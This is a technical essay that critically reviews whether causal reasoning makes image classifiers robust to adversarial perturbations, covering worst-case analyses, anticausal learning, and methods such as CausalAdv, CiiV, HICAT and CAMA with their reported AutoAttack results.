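Schölkopf's essay *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example from credit scoring. An applicant who pays off a debt gets a better score and probably becomes more likely to repay the next loan. An applicant who moves to a richer neighbourhood may also get a better score, but is probably no more likely to repay. A score that uses only causal features is therefore harder to game.

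The applicant could instead leave the debt unpaid and alter the lender's record of it. Debt still causes default, but a causal score goes wrong because the record no longer matches the debt. An adversarial perturbation resembles the altered record because the attacker changes the pixels after the dog has been photographed, when the correct label is already "dog".

The worst case is then quite different. Let the predictor have a coefficient $b_i$ for each feature, and let the attacker change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$ while $Y$ stays the same. The error becomes $(Y - b\cdot X) - b\cdot\delta$. The attacker does best by moving every feature the full distance in whichever direction adds to the existing error, which gives

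$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|Y - b\cdot(X+\delta)\big| = |Y - b\cdot X| + \varepsilon \sum_i |b_i| .$$

The attacker's gain depends only on the size of the coefficients, not on whether the features cause the label. With one causal feature and $b = \beta$, the worst error is $|\eta| + \varepsilon|\beta|$, so a stronger cause lets the attacker add more error.

This doesn't contradict Bühlmann's theorem, because the attack breaks its conditions. The attacker looks at the label before choosing the perturbation (an arrow in Zhang and colleagues' graph represents this), so the features that the predictor sees no longer relate to the label as they did in training.

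### A causal feature that is easy to overwrite

A small example shows how much the two kinds of robustness can differ. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The causal feature is $0.1Y$, so its sign always matches the label. The spurious feature is $+3$ or $-3$, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. One classifier predicts the label from the sign of the causal feature, and the other from the sign of the spurious feature. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2.

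| Test condition | Causal classifier | Spurious classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 90% |
| Attack with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0% | 90% |
| Correlation reversed, no attack | 100% | 10% |

The attack changes the causal feature from $0.1$ to $-0.1$ for positive examples and from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ for negative ones, so the causal classifier gets every example wrong. The spurious feature only shrinks from 3 to 2.8. A better classifier would not help, because the attacker can move a positive and a negative example with the same spurious feature to the same point. The best any classifier can do at that point is predict the more common label, which is right 90% of the time.

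If the features swap sizes, the results under attack also swap, and the causal classifier scores 100% while the spurious one scores 0%. A feature's size relative to $\varepsilon$ protects it from a bounded attacker.

A defender of the causal argument could reply that an attacker who overwrites the causal feature has changed the content, so the perturbation isn't valid. This seems fair for photographs, where a dog's shape covers many pixels and people can still see it after a perturbation of 8/255. But the reply also assumes that causal features are large and spurious ones are small, and a spurious feature such as a pasture in the background can be large too.

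Causal priors look strongest when a correlation in the training data reverses in the test data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) tested this, without any adversarial attack, on images of red and green digits. The colour matched the label for 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A normally trained network fell from 87.4% accuracy in training to 17.1% in the test. The paper's method, which looks for patterns whose relation to the label stays the same across sets of training data, reached 66.9% in the test, and a network that saw only grey digits reached 73.0%.

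### Do pixels cause labels?

The linear result assumed that the input causes the label, but for images the label seems to cause the input. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the example of a person who intends to write a 7, which causes the hand movements that produce the image. The classifier has to infer the cause from its effect, which they call anticausal prediction. In *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2025) describe the asymmetry in terms of interventions: changing the label changes the distribution of images, but changing the image does not change the label.

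This is a problem for the worst-case argument. If the image has no effect on the label, the causal coefficient is zero. For a label with mean zero, setting $X$ to $x$ gives the predictor $bX$ a risk of $\mathrm{Var}(Y) + (bx)^2$, which is bounded over all $x$ only if $b = 0$. The predictor with the best guarantee against unlimited interventions on the image therefore ignores the image.

Schölkopf's *Causality for Machine Learning* describes adversarial attacks as interventions that show how fragile anticausal prediction is, and hypothesizes that when a model predicts effects from causes, adversarial examples should be impossible or at least harder to find. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) keeps only the weaker hypothesis, that they should be harder to find.

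*Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) explains why it might matter whether a model works from cause to effect or from effect to cause. A process can be simple and stable when run forwards but hard to reverse, like multiplying two large primes. In many physical problems, a tiny error in measuring an effect leads to a huge error in the inferred cause. An ordinary classifier is trained to infer the cause from the effect in a single step. Kilbertus and colleagues propose searching through possible causes instead, running each one forwards and checking whether it produces the observed effect. To classify a picture of a cat, a program could render objects from every angle until one matched the picture.

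They prove that such a search finds a valid cause whenever one exists, provided the forward model is known, deterministic and has finitely many inputs. Each cause has one label, so they conclude that the procedure "cannot be fooled". They acknowledge that the guarantee fails if an attacker can exploit imperfections in the renderer.

The guarantee relies on exact matches, and a perturbed photograph of a cat will usually match no rendering exactly. The search then returns no label, which avoids a wrong answer but counts as a failure when researchers measure robust accuracy. A practical version would have to accept the nearest rendering. If the attacker can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the true rendering is still within $\varepsilon$ of the perturbed image. A wrong rendering can be equally near only if it is within $2\varepsilon$ of the true one. The search is therefore safe when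 renderings of different categories are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, which they are not in the two-feature example. Running the model forwards helps by removing the instability of a learned inverse, but the categories still have to be far enough apart.

Some researchers reject the premise that image classification is anticausal. In the dialogue that closes *Invariant Risk Minimization*, one of two invented students points out that classifiers learn to predict human annotations, which annotators produce by looking at the pixels. On this view, the image causes the label. A tumour biopsy is different, because its result isn't derived from the X-ray that a classifier sees. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) contrasts this view with Schölkopf's and adds that normal training should work quite well if the image causes the label.

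On the annotator view, classifying photographs already means predicting effects from causes. By Schölkopf's hypothesis, ordinary classifiers should then be hard to fool, but their robust accuracy is about zero, which counts against the hypothesis. A defender could answer that these classifiers have learned the annotators' rule only for typical photographs. Schölkopf and colleagues made a similar point in 2012, arguing that a function learned from limited data may be accurate only where training inputs were common, even when the relation between cause and effect stays fixed. I think this answer is right, but it means that knowing a network predicts effects from causes is not enough to predict how it behaves on perturbed images.

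Zhang and colleagues avoid the dispute by making hidden content the cause of both image and label, but the network must still infer content from pixels, which is an anticausal problem. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) suggests that causal models might be unsuitable for describing features as low-level as pixels, although partial causal knowledge could still be enough to show that a change of classification is unjustified.

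### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that training a network to resist attacks often makes it rely more on spurious features. If those features were the source of adversarial vulnerability, such training should make it rely on them less.

They began with linear regression on normally distributed data, in which the label depends on some features and is merely correlated with others. Squaring the worst-case error and averaging it gives the loss that adversarial training minimises:

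$$L(b) = \sigma_b^2 + 2c\,\varepsilon\,\sigma_b \|b\| + \varepsilon^2 \|b\|^2, \qquad c = \sqrt{2/\pi}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the ordinary squared error. The norm $\|b\|$ measures the size of the coefficients. It is the sum of their absolute values if the attacker can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, and their Euclidean length if the limit is on the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

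The causal coefficients minimise $\sigma_b$, so moving slightly away from them barely raises ordinary error, while reducing $\|b\|$ immediately weakens the attack. If a spurious feature is nearly a copy of the causal one, a weight of one half on each gives nearly the same predictions as a weight of 1 on the causal feature, but the weight vector has length 0.71 instead of 1. Splitting the weight therefore makes the model more robust to a Euclidean attacker. It doesn't help against an attacker with a separate limit for each feature, because the attack's effect then depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way. But if the spurious copy is three times as large, a weight of one third on it alone gives nearly the same predictions, and the sum falls to 0.33.

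Calculations with two causal and three spurious features showed the same pattern. Euclidean attacks increased reliance on the spurious features, but attacks with a separate limit for each feature did so only when the spurious features were on a larger scale.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten trained with a limit on the Euclidean size of the perturbation and ten with a limit on the change to each pixel value. They compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same category and from random categories. Nine of the ten Euclidean networks and five of the ten per-pixel networks lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than normally trained networks did. The normal ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and the version trained against the largest Euclidean perturbations lost 18.9%. In a similar test with land birds and water birds,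 adversarial training widened the accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds for all ten Euclidean networks and six of the ten per-pixel networks.

Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary pictures, which could exaggerate such comparisons. Moayeri and colleagues addressed this with two more sets of pictures. Blur and noise, which damage objects and backgrounds alike, lowered accuracy roughly in proportion to each network's ordinary accuracy. Photographs of household objects in people's homes lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained networks by more than this proportion would predict. These photographs also show objects from odd angles, so backgrounds may not explain the whole drop. The evidence is fairly convincing for Euclidean attacks and mixed for the per-pixel limit that most researchers use.

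They also planted a spurious feature directly by tinting most CIFAR-10 pictures from five categories red and most from the other five green, then trained networks normally. Accuracy under attack was higher when the tint predicted the category more reliably, as long as the test images kept the same correlation. It rose up to four times as much as clean accuracy did. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual attack limit of 8/255, so an attacker with that limit could not undo it.

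Moayeri and colleagues accept that these spurious features may differ from those that other researchers blame for adversarial examples, which seems the best way to reconcile the findings. A pasture and a faint texture can both be spurious, but a small perturbation can reverse only the texture. Removing spurious features could therefore raise or lower robust accuracy, depending on which ones are removed.

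### What robustness to shifts does require

A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) can seem to support the causal argument. It concerns an agent, such as a classifier, that has to make good decisions after changes to the process that generates its data. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible decision rule in the changed environment. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of that process. The approximation becomes exact as the regret goes to zero.

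The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. It applies one intervention with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$, and slowly varies $p$ until the agent's best action switches. At that point the two actions have equal expected value, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities in the causal model. Enough of these switching points determine the whole model, including causal relations between variables that the agent never observes. This works for almost all environments, except finely tuned ones.

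The agent must cope with local interventions on all the variables in its environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as moving an object to the left. Random mixtures of such rules also count. The proof assumes the agent is told which change has occurred, because anything necessary in that easier case is also necessary when the agent isn't told.

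Richens and Everitt mention adversarial robustness as an example of a shift that interventions can represent, but an attack such as PGD is not a local intervention, because how it changes one pixel depends on the other pixels, the label and the network's weights. Resisting changes of 8/255 demonstrates robustness to only a narrow set of shifts, so the theorem does not imply that the network has learned causes.

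The theorem also doesn't show that a causal model would stop an attacker. Richens and Everitt prove a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions, including under interventions that depend on other variables. But this result assumes that whoever uses the model knows which intervention has taken place, and a defender usually doesn't know what the attacker has done to a particular image.

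## Do causal terms improve adversarial training?

Several groups have added a causal term to the adversarial training loss. In their own experiments, networks trained with the term have higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than the same networks trained without it, usually by one to four percentage points. It is much less clear that causal reasoning is responsible for the gain, because each term also acts as a regulariser, an extra penalty that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

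### A second classifier for style

CausalAdv, the method of Zhang and colleagues, tries to make the relation between style and label the same in natural and attacked images. Its loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x+\delta),y\big) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(x),y\big) + \lambda\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(g(\hat s(x+\delta)),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(\hat s(x)),y\big)\Big].$$

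CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, $h$ is the network, and $\delta$ is a perturbation that PGD recomputes during training. The second classifier, $g$, takes only an estimate $\hat s$ of the image's style as input. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are zero, only the first term remains, which is ordinary adversarial training. Another version of CausalAdv replaces the label in the first term with the network's prediction for the clean image. With $\lambda = 0$, this version becomes TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training that penalises disagreement between predictions on clean and perturbed images.

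Nobody can observe style directly, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the network's representation $r$. The last layer multiplies $r$ by the label weights $W_c$ to get the category scores, which serve as the estimate of content. For style they take the directions of $r$ that the label weights ignore (the orthogonal complement of $W_c$) and add Gaussian noise $n$ to stand for the range of possible styles:

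$$\hat s = W_s r + \sigma n, \qquad W_s M W_c^{\top} = 0 .$$

Here $M$ is the covariance matrix of $r$. If $r$ is Gaussian, this condition makes the two estimates statistically independent, as content and style are in the causal graph. The loss averaged over the noise has no simple formula, but it has an upper bound when $g$ is linear. The bound adds $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\|w_j - w_y\|^2$ to the score of each wrong category $j$, where $w_j$ and $w_y$ are the weights of $g$ for that category and the correct one, so $g$ has to get the label right by a wider margin.

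The style term is low when $g$ predicts the label correctly from style, so it trains the shared representation to carry label information in the style directions. But in the causal graph, style alone carries no information about the label. If $\hat s$ were the graph's style, $g$ could only guess on natural images, and that part of the loss would provide no useful training signal. In practice the term looks more like a second adversarially trained classifier, which uses the directions that the first one does not use.

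On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, the causal term raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a large network (WRN-34-10) from 49.58% to 51.56% with ordinary adversarial training and from 52.46% to 54.09% with TRADES. Hypersphere embedding, a variant of adversarial training without a causal term, reached 53.74% in the same comparison.

AutoAttack is a reasonable test because CausalAdv needs $g$ only during training and the finished model is an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on a smaller network, ResNet-18, by adding the causal loss to PGD's objective. Accuracy fell only from 51.82% to 51.68%. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered accuracy to 48.05%, so the 20-step results somewhat overstate the method's robustness.

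Those 20-step results suggest that the term acts as a regulariser. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks and then falls as training continues. The term improved the ResNet-18's robust accuracy by 2.5 points at its peak (51.92% to 54.44%) and by 5.4 points at the end of training (46.38% to 51.82%). At the peak, it also lowered clean accuracy by three points. These figures come from a non-linear $g$, although the bound assumes a linear one. With a linear $g$, the best result was 53.36%, and against the Carlini-Wagner attack, another standard method, the gain shrank to 0.4 points.

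The paper on CausalDiff, a later defence that combines a causal model with purification, lists much lower robust accuracy for CausalAdv. The setup could explain part of the gap, because the ResNet-18 scores above range from 48.05% to 54.44% depending on when training stops and how long the attack runs. A smaller network alone probably wouldn't explain a large gap, since the WRN-34-10 scored only 0.7 points more than the ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD. A low score counts against the causal term only if ordinary adversarial training does at least as well in the same setup.

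### Instrumental variables

Other methods borrow instrumental variables from economics to measure an effect when a confounder is hidden. An instrumental variable shifts the suspected cause but is unrelated to the confounder. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) introduces the idea with the effect of education on earnings. Ability affects both, and nobody can measure it fully, so the economist David Card used distance to the nearest college as the instrumental variable. People who grow up near a college tend to study longer, but the distance should not affect their earnings in any other way.

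Suppose that growing up near a college adds half a year of education on average, and $1,000 to yearly earnings. Each year of education is then worth $2,000. Ability drops out because it is the same on average in both groups. In general, if $Y = wX + cC$ with a hidden confounder $C$, and the instrument $R$ takes the values 0 and 1, then

$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R=0]}{\mathbb{E}[X \mid R=1] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid R=0]} .$$

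The instrument has to change $X$, be independent of $C$, and affect $Y$ only through $X$.

### Looking at a picture from nine places

CiiV, the method in *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention*, uses simulated eye movements as the instrument. Receptors in the human retina are packed more densely at the centre of gaze than towards the edges. CiiV imitates this with nine centres of gaze, placed at one sixth, one half and five sixths of the image's width and height. It keeps a random selection of pixels around each centre, densest near the centre, after randomly changing the brightness.

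The method assumes that the effect of causal features on the network's output is proportional to $\alpha$, the share of pixels that a mask keeps, while the confounder adds a fixed amount $k$. With mask $i$ the output is then $\alpha_i D + k$, where $D$ is the full causal effect. The added loss compares pairs of masks:

$$\big|\alpha_j(\alpha_i D + k) - \alpha_i(\alpha_j D + k)\big| = |\alpha_j - \alpha_i|\,|k| .$$

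The causal effect cancels, so training can reduce the loss by reducing $k$. Two masks that keep the same share of pixels give no penalty. The cancellation assumes that the causal effect is proportional to the share of pixels kept. A pasture behind a cow also fills much of the picture, so its effect would grow with the mask and escape the penalty. The paper accepts this limitation and targets only small, fragile patterns.

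The instrument has a more basic problem. In CiiV's graph, $Y$ is the network's prediction, and the confounder affects it by a path that bypasses the image. But a trained network's prediction depends only on the image it receives, so researchers can change the image and measure the effect on the prediction without an instrument. The confounding is in how photographs and labels are associated in the training data, and masking a photograph gives no new information about what caused its label.

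CiiV could still be a good regulariser, and its reported gains are large. With a ResNet-18 and perturbations of up to 8/255, adding CiiV to adversarial training raised AutoAttack accuracy as follows.

| Dataset | Adversarial training | With CiiV |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 43.18% | 54.21% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 20.04% | 32.01% |
| mini-ImageNet (100 categories, larger images) | 13.52% | 19.30% |

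Clean accuracy fell by 2.6 to 6.9 points. Even without adversarial training, CiiV scored 43.23% on CIFAR-10.

Most of this robustness comes from the masking. On CIFAR-100, an undefended network scored 0.0%, random masks alone gave 18.32%, and adding the causal loss raised this to 23.05%. AutoAttack also tends to overestimate the robustness of defences like random masks. CiiV's CIFAR-10 result without adversarial training looks especially suspicious. It kept 82.48% accuracy under perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, only 4.4 points below its clean accuracy, while the adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues kept 70.90% at the same limit.

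*Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* includes several checks for misleading gradients, but they are weak. One of its gradient-free attacks left an undefended network with 68.60% accuracy at twice the usual perturbation limit, so surviving that attack is little evidence of robustness. The checks also omit the standard adaptive attack on a randomised defence, which averages the gradient over many random draws.

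### Noise inside the network

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, moved the instrument from the pixels to the network's internal features. They started from the information bottleneck, which trains a representation $Z$ to keep information about the label $Y$ and discard other information about the image $X$. It minimises $-I(Z;Y) + \alpha I(Z;X)$, where the mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. In practice the network learns a Gaussian distribution over its features and samples from it.

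The causal term treats the noise in each sample as an instrument. It divides the change in the network's output by the noise $r_i$ to get a slope $w_i$, and penalises differences between the slopes from different samples, $\beta\sum_{i\neq j}|w_i - w_j|$. This penalty trains the network to respond to noise in a steady, linear way. But the noise shifts both robust and fragile features, so it is hard to see how comparing slopes could separate the two.

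Without adversarial training, adding the causal term to the bottleneck raised MNIST accuracy under 20-step PGD from 41.84% to 53.71%, with perturbations of up to 50/255. On CIFAR-10, using AlexNet (an older and simpler network), also without adversarial training, the term raised AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 from 18.60% to 28.7%.

These models also draw random samples, and Hua and colleagues cite earlier work which found that bottleneck models can have misleading gradients. A common warning sign is that a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one. The plain bottleneck shows this sign on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy is 39.40% under a one-step black-box attack and 41.89% under the white-box version. The causal model does not show it under 20-step PGD, but its white-box accuracy is only 0.13 points below its black-box accuracy, a gap well within the variation between runs.

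Hua and colleagues also provide a rare outside test of CiiV. They measured its AutoAttack accuracy at 26.33% on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, and at 18.34% on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, a deeper network than the one that had scored 23.05%. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training scored 61.20% under 20-step PGD, compared with 33.62% for CiiV. That baseline seems too high for AlexNet, though, given that Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 51.92% under a 20-step attack.

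### The attack as its own instrument

Kim and colleagues use the attack itself as the instrument. They start with an adversarially trained network and record the change $Z$ that an attack causes in the features of its last convolutional layer. They then train two small networks against each other. One learns to turn $Z$ into "causal features" that lead to the correct label when added to the features of the clean image. The other learns to distort $Z$ to make this as hard as possible, while a penalty keeps its output close to the original $Z$.

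Kim and colleagues then search for an image, within 8/255 of the original, that gives the same prediction as the causal features. Finally, they train a network with an existing adversarial loss plus a term that pulls its predictions on attacked images towards those from the causal features.

$Z$ is a poor instrument because the attacker computes it from the image, the label and the network's weights, so it is unlikely to be independent of the confounders. To test whether $Z$ directly affects the prediction, Kim and colleagues feed it alone to the rest of the network. Accuracy is 0.0%, and they conclude that $Z$ contains no useful information about the label. But an input with no information would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so 0.0% means that $Z$ contains information that points the network away from the correct label.

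The extra term nevertheless helps consistently. Kim and colleagues added it to five kinds of adversarial training, using three networks and three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and Tiny-ImageNet. AutoAttack accuracy rose in all 45 comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.9 points. The perturbation limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 4/255 for Tiny-ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10 the gain was 2.0 to 3.9 points over ordinary adversarial training but only 0.6 to 1.3 points over the four stronger methods. One of these, adversarial weight perturbation, also perturbs the network's weights during training, which has nothing to do with causes. With the WRN-34-10 it raised accuracy from 45.6% to 50.1%, compared with 49.5% for the causal term, and the two together gave 51.1%. The causal term and this regulariser seem to do much of the same work. (The pattern is less clear on the other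 two datasets.)

### Double machine learning

The same three researchers, Lee, Kim and Ro, tried another tool from econometrics in *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning* (2023). They noticed that adversarially trained networks are much less robust on some categories than on others. Deeper networks and better training methods did not remove the gap.

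Double machine learning estimates the effect $\theta$ of a treatment $t$, such as the dose of a drug, on an outcome $y$, such as blood pressure, when patient characteristics $x$ influence both. One model predicts the outcome from $x$ and another predicts the dose. Each leaves a residual, the part that $x$ doesn't predict, and $\theta$ is the slope of the outcome residual against the dose residual. To avoid bias, researchers fit the two models on one half of the data and estimate $\theta$ on the other.

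In the adversarial version, the treatment is a perturbation that fools the network and the outcome is the network's prediction. Lee and colleagues arrive at

$$\hat\theta = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\frac{\partial f(x+t)}{\partial t}\right],$$

where $f$ is the network and $p$ is the probability of finding such a perturbation, which they approximate by the network's confidence in the wrong category. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to further changes in the attacked image. The weight in front is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 but only 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9, so attacks that barely succeed count most. Training then tries to make $\hat\theta$ small.

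Lee and colleagues report large gains in robustness for convolutional networks and transformers on four datasets. But a penalty on the network's sensitivity to its input can be justified without causal theory. Double machine learning is meant for data in which nobody controlled the treatment. In adversarial training, however, researchers can apply any perturbation to any image and compute its effect exactly.

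### Backgrounds that help and backgrounds that mislead

HICAT, a method from June 2026, targets backgrounds, a more familiar kind of spurious feature. It builds on inverse adversarial examples, which are images perturbed to make a network more confident in the correct label. An earlier method, UIAT, trains a network to treat attacked images like these confident ones. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence often comes from the background, which fits Moayeri and colleagues' finding that adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds. Removing backgrounds altogether lowered accuracy for many ImageNet categories, so HICAT removes only part of their influence.

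For each inverse example, the network computes category scores $\check z$ for the whole image and $\check z_B$ for the background alone. The corrected scores are

$$\check z^{*} = \check z - w\,\check z_B, \qquad w = \frac{1-b}{2},$$

and training pulls the predictions on attacked images towards them. The number $b$ is supposed to be near 1 for a helpful background and near $-1$ for a misleading one. To find it, a separate classifier looks at the original image and at a copy with noise in place of the object. If $d$ is the resulting drop in its confidence in the correct label, the formula for $b$ simplifies to $d/(|d|+\xi)$, where $\xi$ is a tiny constant.

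So $b$ is almost exactly 1 whenever hiding the object lowers confidence, and almost exactly $-1$ whenever hiding it raises confidence. A drop in confidence shows that the object matters, but it gives little evidence about whether the background helps. A small network then learns to predict $b$ from the image, and HICAT uses the network's smoother estimates in training.

With the WRN-28-10 network, HICAT's AutoAttack accuracy was higher than UIAT's on all three datasets: 54.56% against 52.17% on CIFAR-10, 31.24% against 29.03% on CIFAR-100, and 42.85% against 40.18% on ImageNet, where the perturbation limit was 4/255. Its clean accuracy was also three to five points higher. HICAT gets some help from a robust network that other researchers had already trained, which it uses to locate objects.

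Luo and colleagues also tested whether the estimate of $b$ matters. On CIFAR-10, fixed weights for the added terms gave 52.99%, one weight per category gave 53.73%, and a separate weight for each image gave 54.56%. This pattern is the best evidence that any of these methods gains from its causal component, because an arbitrary penalty would not obviously produce it. Shuffling the values of $b$ among the images would be a sharper test. HICAT also clearly regularises, since its robust accuracy differed by 2.86 points between training and test images, compared with 7.92 for UIAT.

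### Comparing the gains

The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with and without each method's additions.

| Source | Baseline | Network | Without | With | Random model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 49.58% | 51.56% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 52.46% | 54.09% | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 45.6% | 49.5% | No |
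| Luo and colleagues | UIAT | WRN-28-10 | 52.17% | 54.56% | No |
| *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* | Adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 43.18% | 54.21% | Yes |
| Hua and colleagues | Information bottleneck | AlexNet | 18.60% | 28.7% | Yes |

Both gains of ten points or more came from models with random components, where AutoAttack is least reliable. The gains of 1.6 to 3.9 points are easier to believe, but differences in training can change results by as much. Ordinary adversarial training of a WRN-34-10 gave 49.58% in one paper and 45.6% in another. Adding a causal term raised the second paper's result to 49.5%, about the same as the first paper's result without one.

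## Do causal generative models classify more robustly?

The causal terms discussed so far change how a network learns, but the finished network still goes straight from pixels to a label. A generative classifier works the other way round. It contains a model of how images of each category come about, and it picks the label under which the given image is most probable. Bayes' rule turns those probabilities into a prediction:

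$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x \mid c)\,p(c)} .$$

The ten CIFAR-10 classes are equally common, so the choice of label depends only on $p(x \mid y)$. Scoring each label this way resembles the search through possible causes that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed, except that their search requires an exact match.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) links the hope of robustness to the "off-manifold" conjecture that perturbations push images out of the region where natural images lie. A good generative model should assign such images low probability. But the wrong label can still score highest even when an image is improbable under every label.

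The label is also a tiny part of what a generative model learns. A strong model needs about 3.11 bits per pixel value, or roughly 9,550 bits in total, to describe a CIFAR-10 image. Knowing which of ten equally common categories the image belongs to saves at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ of those bits, so a model can describe images very well and still compare labels badly.

### CAMA

Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, added a causal graph to this idea. Their model, CAMA, assumes that an image $X$ has three separate causes:

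$$Y \to X, \qquad M \to X, \qquad Z \to X.$$

$Y$ is the label, $M$ covers whatever someone could manipulate, such as the position of a handwritten digit, and $Z$ covers the remaining causes, such as the writer's style. A valid perturbation is defined as an intervention on $M$ that does not change $Y$ or $Z$. It also doesn't change how a digit's identity and style affect the image, so the model only has to infer the change in $M$.

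CAMA is a variational autoencoder with separate hidden numbers for $M$ and $Z$. It works as follows:

1. In the decoder, three small networks turn the label, the manipulation and the style into features, and a fourth network merges these into an image.
2. In the encoder, one network estimates $m$ from the image, and another estimates $z$ from the image, $m$ and a candidate label.
3. Training on clean images fixes $m = 0$ and maximises a lower bound on the probability of each image and its label, $\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log \tfrac{p(x \mid y, z, m=0)\,p(y)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x, y, m=0)}\big]$, where $q$ is the encoder. If the training set includes manipulated images, the encoder infers $m$ for them.
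4. To classify an image, CAMA estimates $m$ and then tries every label in turn. For each one it samples several styles and calculates how well label, style and manipulation together account for the image.

CAMA can also adapt at test time. Given a batch of unlabelled images, it adjusts only the networks that handle $M$ to make the images more probable, leaving the decoder's networks for label and style fixed. It sums the probabilities over all labels because the correct ones are unknown.

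### Shifted digits and attacked images

On MNIST digits shifted horizontally or vertically, CAMA without this fine-tuning did only slightly better than an ordinary network. Fine-tuning on shifted test digits clearly helped, and 1% of them was enough. Training an ordinary network on one kind of shift could make it worse at the other, but this did not happen with CAMA.

Zhang, Zhang and Li also tested the fast gradient sign method and PGD on MNIST. CAMA was much more accurate than the ordinary network under both attacks, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 percentage points. Their CIFAR-10 test used only aeroplanes and frogs, because classifiers built on variational autoencoders classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly when all ten categories were used. With two categories, CAMA was less accurate than an ordinary network on clean images (88.85% against 95.60%) but was again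 more robust. Fine-tuning mostly added 5 to 8 points.

The gains from fine-tuning are weak evidence of robustness. In the aeroplane and frog test, the researchers computed the perturbations once, then measured accuracy on them before and after fine-tuning. An adaptive attacker would have taken the fine-tuning into account. In the graph, nothing causes $M$, so PGD doesn't fit it, because PGD uses the label and the model's weights. Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge in their conclusion that their design excludes such attacks.

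Four years later, *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a rival method, reported CAMA's accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 task as 32.19% on clean images and 3.38% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Only about one in ten of CAMA's correct answers survived the attack. Researchers have little reason to tune a competing method well, but the clean figure is consistent with the original paper's admission about ten categories. CAMA did better against StAdv, with 27.54% accuracy. StAdv slightly warps the image, which is closer to the shifts CAMA was designed for.

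### Is the causal part needed?

In the published NeurIPS meta-review of *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), the meta-reviewer recommended the paper on balance but called its causal aspect "somewhat decorative". The meta-reviewer agreed with a referee that CAMA is essentially a variational autoencoder with factorised hidden variables, and added that CAMA never performs a true intervention or computes a counterfactual.

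For images, this objection seems right. Intervening on a variable differs from merely observing it only if something else in the graph causes it. No arrow points into $M$, so

$$p(x, y \mid \mathrm{do}(m=0)) = p(x, y \mid m=0),$$

as the paper itself notes. Someone could delete the "do" everywhere and train exactly the same model. The graph does motivate the choice of which networks to fine-tune, but so would the plainer thought that a shifted 7 is still a 7.

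The meta-reviewer also suspected that CAMA looked robust only because it was inaccurate, since more accurate models might be more fragile. In the later figures, CAMA was neither accurate nor robust on CIFAR-10.

The graph does more work in the paper's experiments on synthetic tables of measurements. Here the label has known causes $A$ and known effects $X$, and other variables $C$ also influence those effects. CAMA predicts with

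$$p(y \mid a, x, c) \propto p(y \mid a)\, p(x \mid y, c).$$

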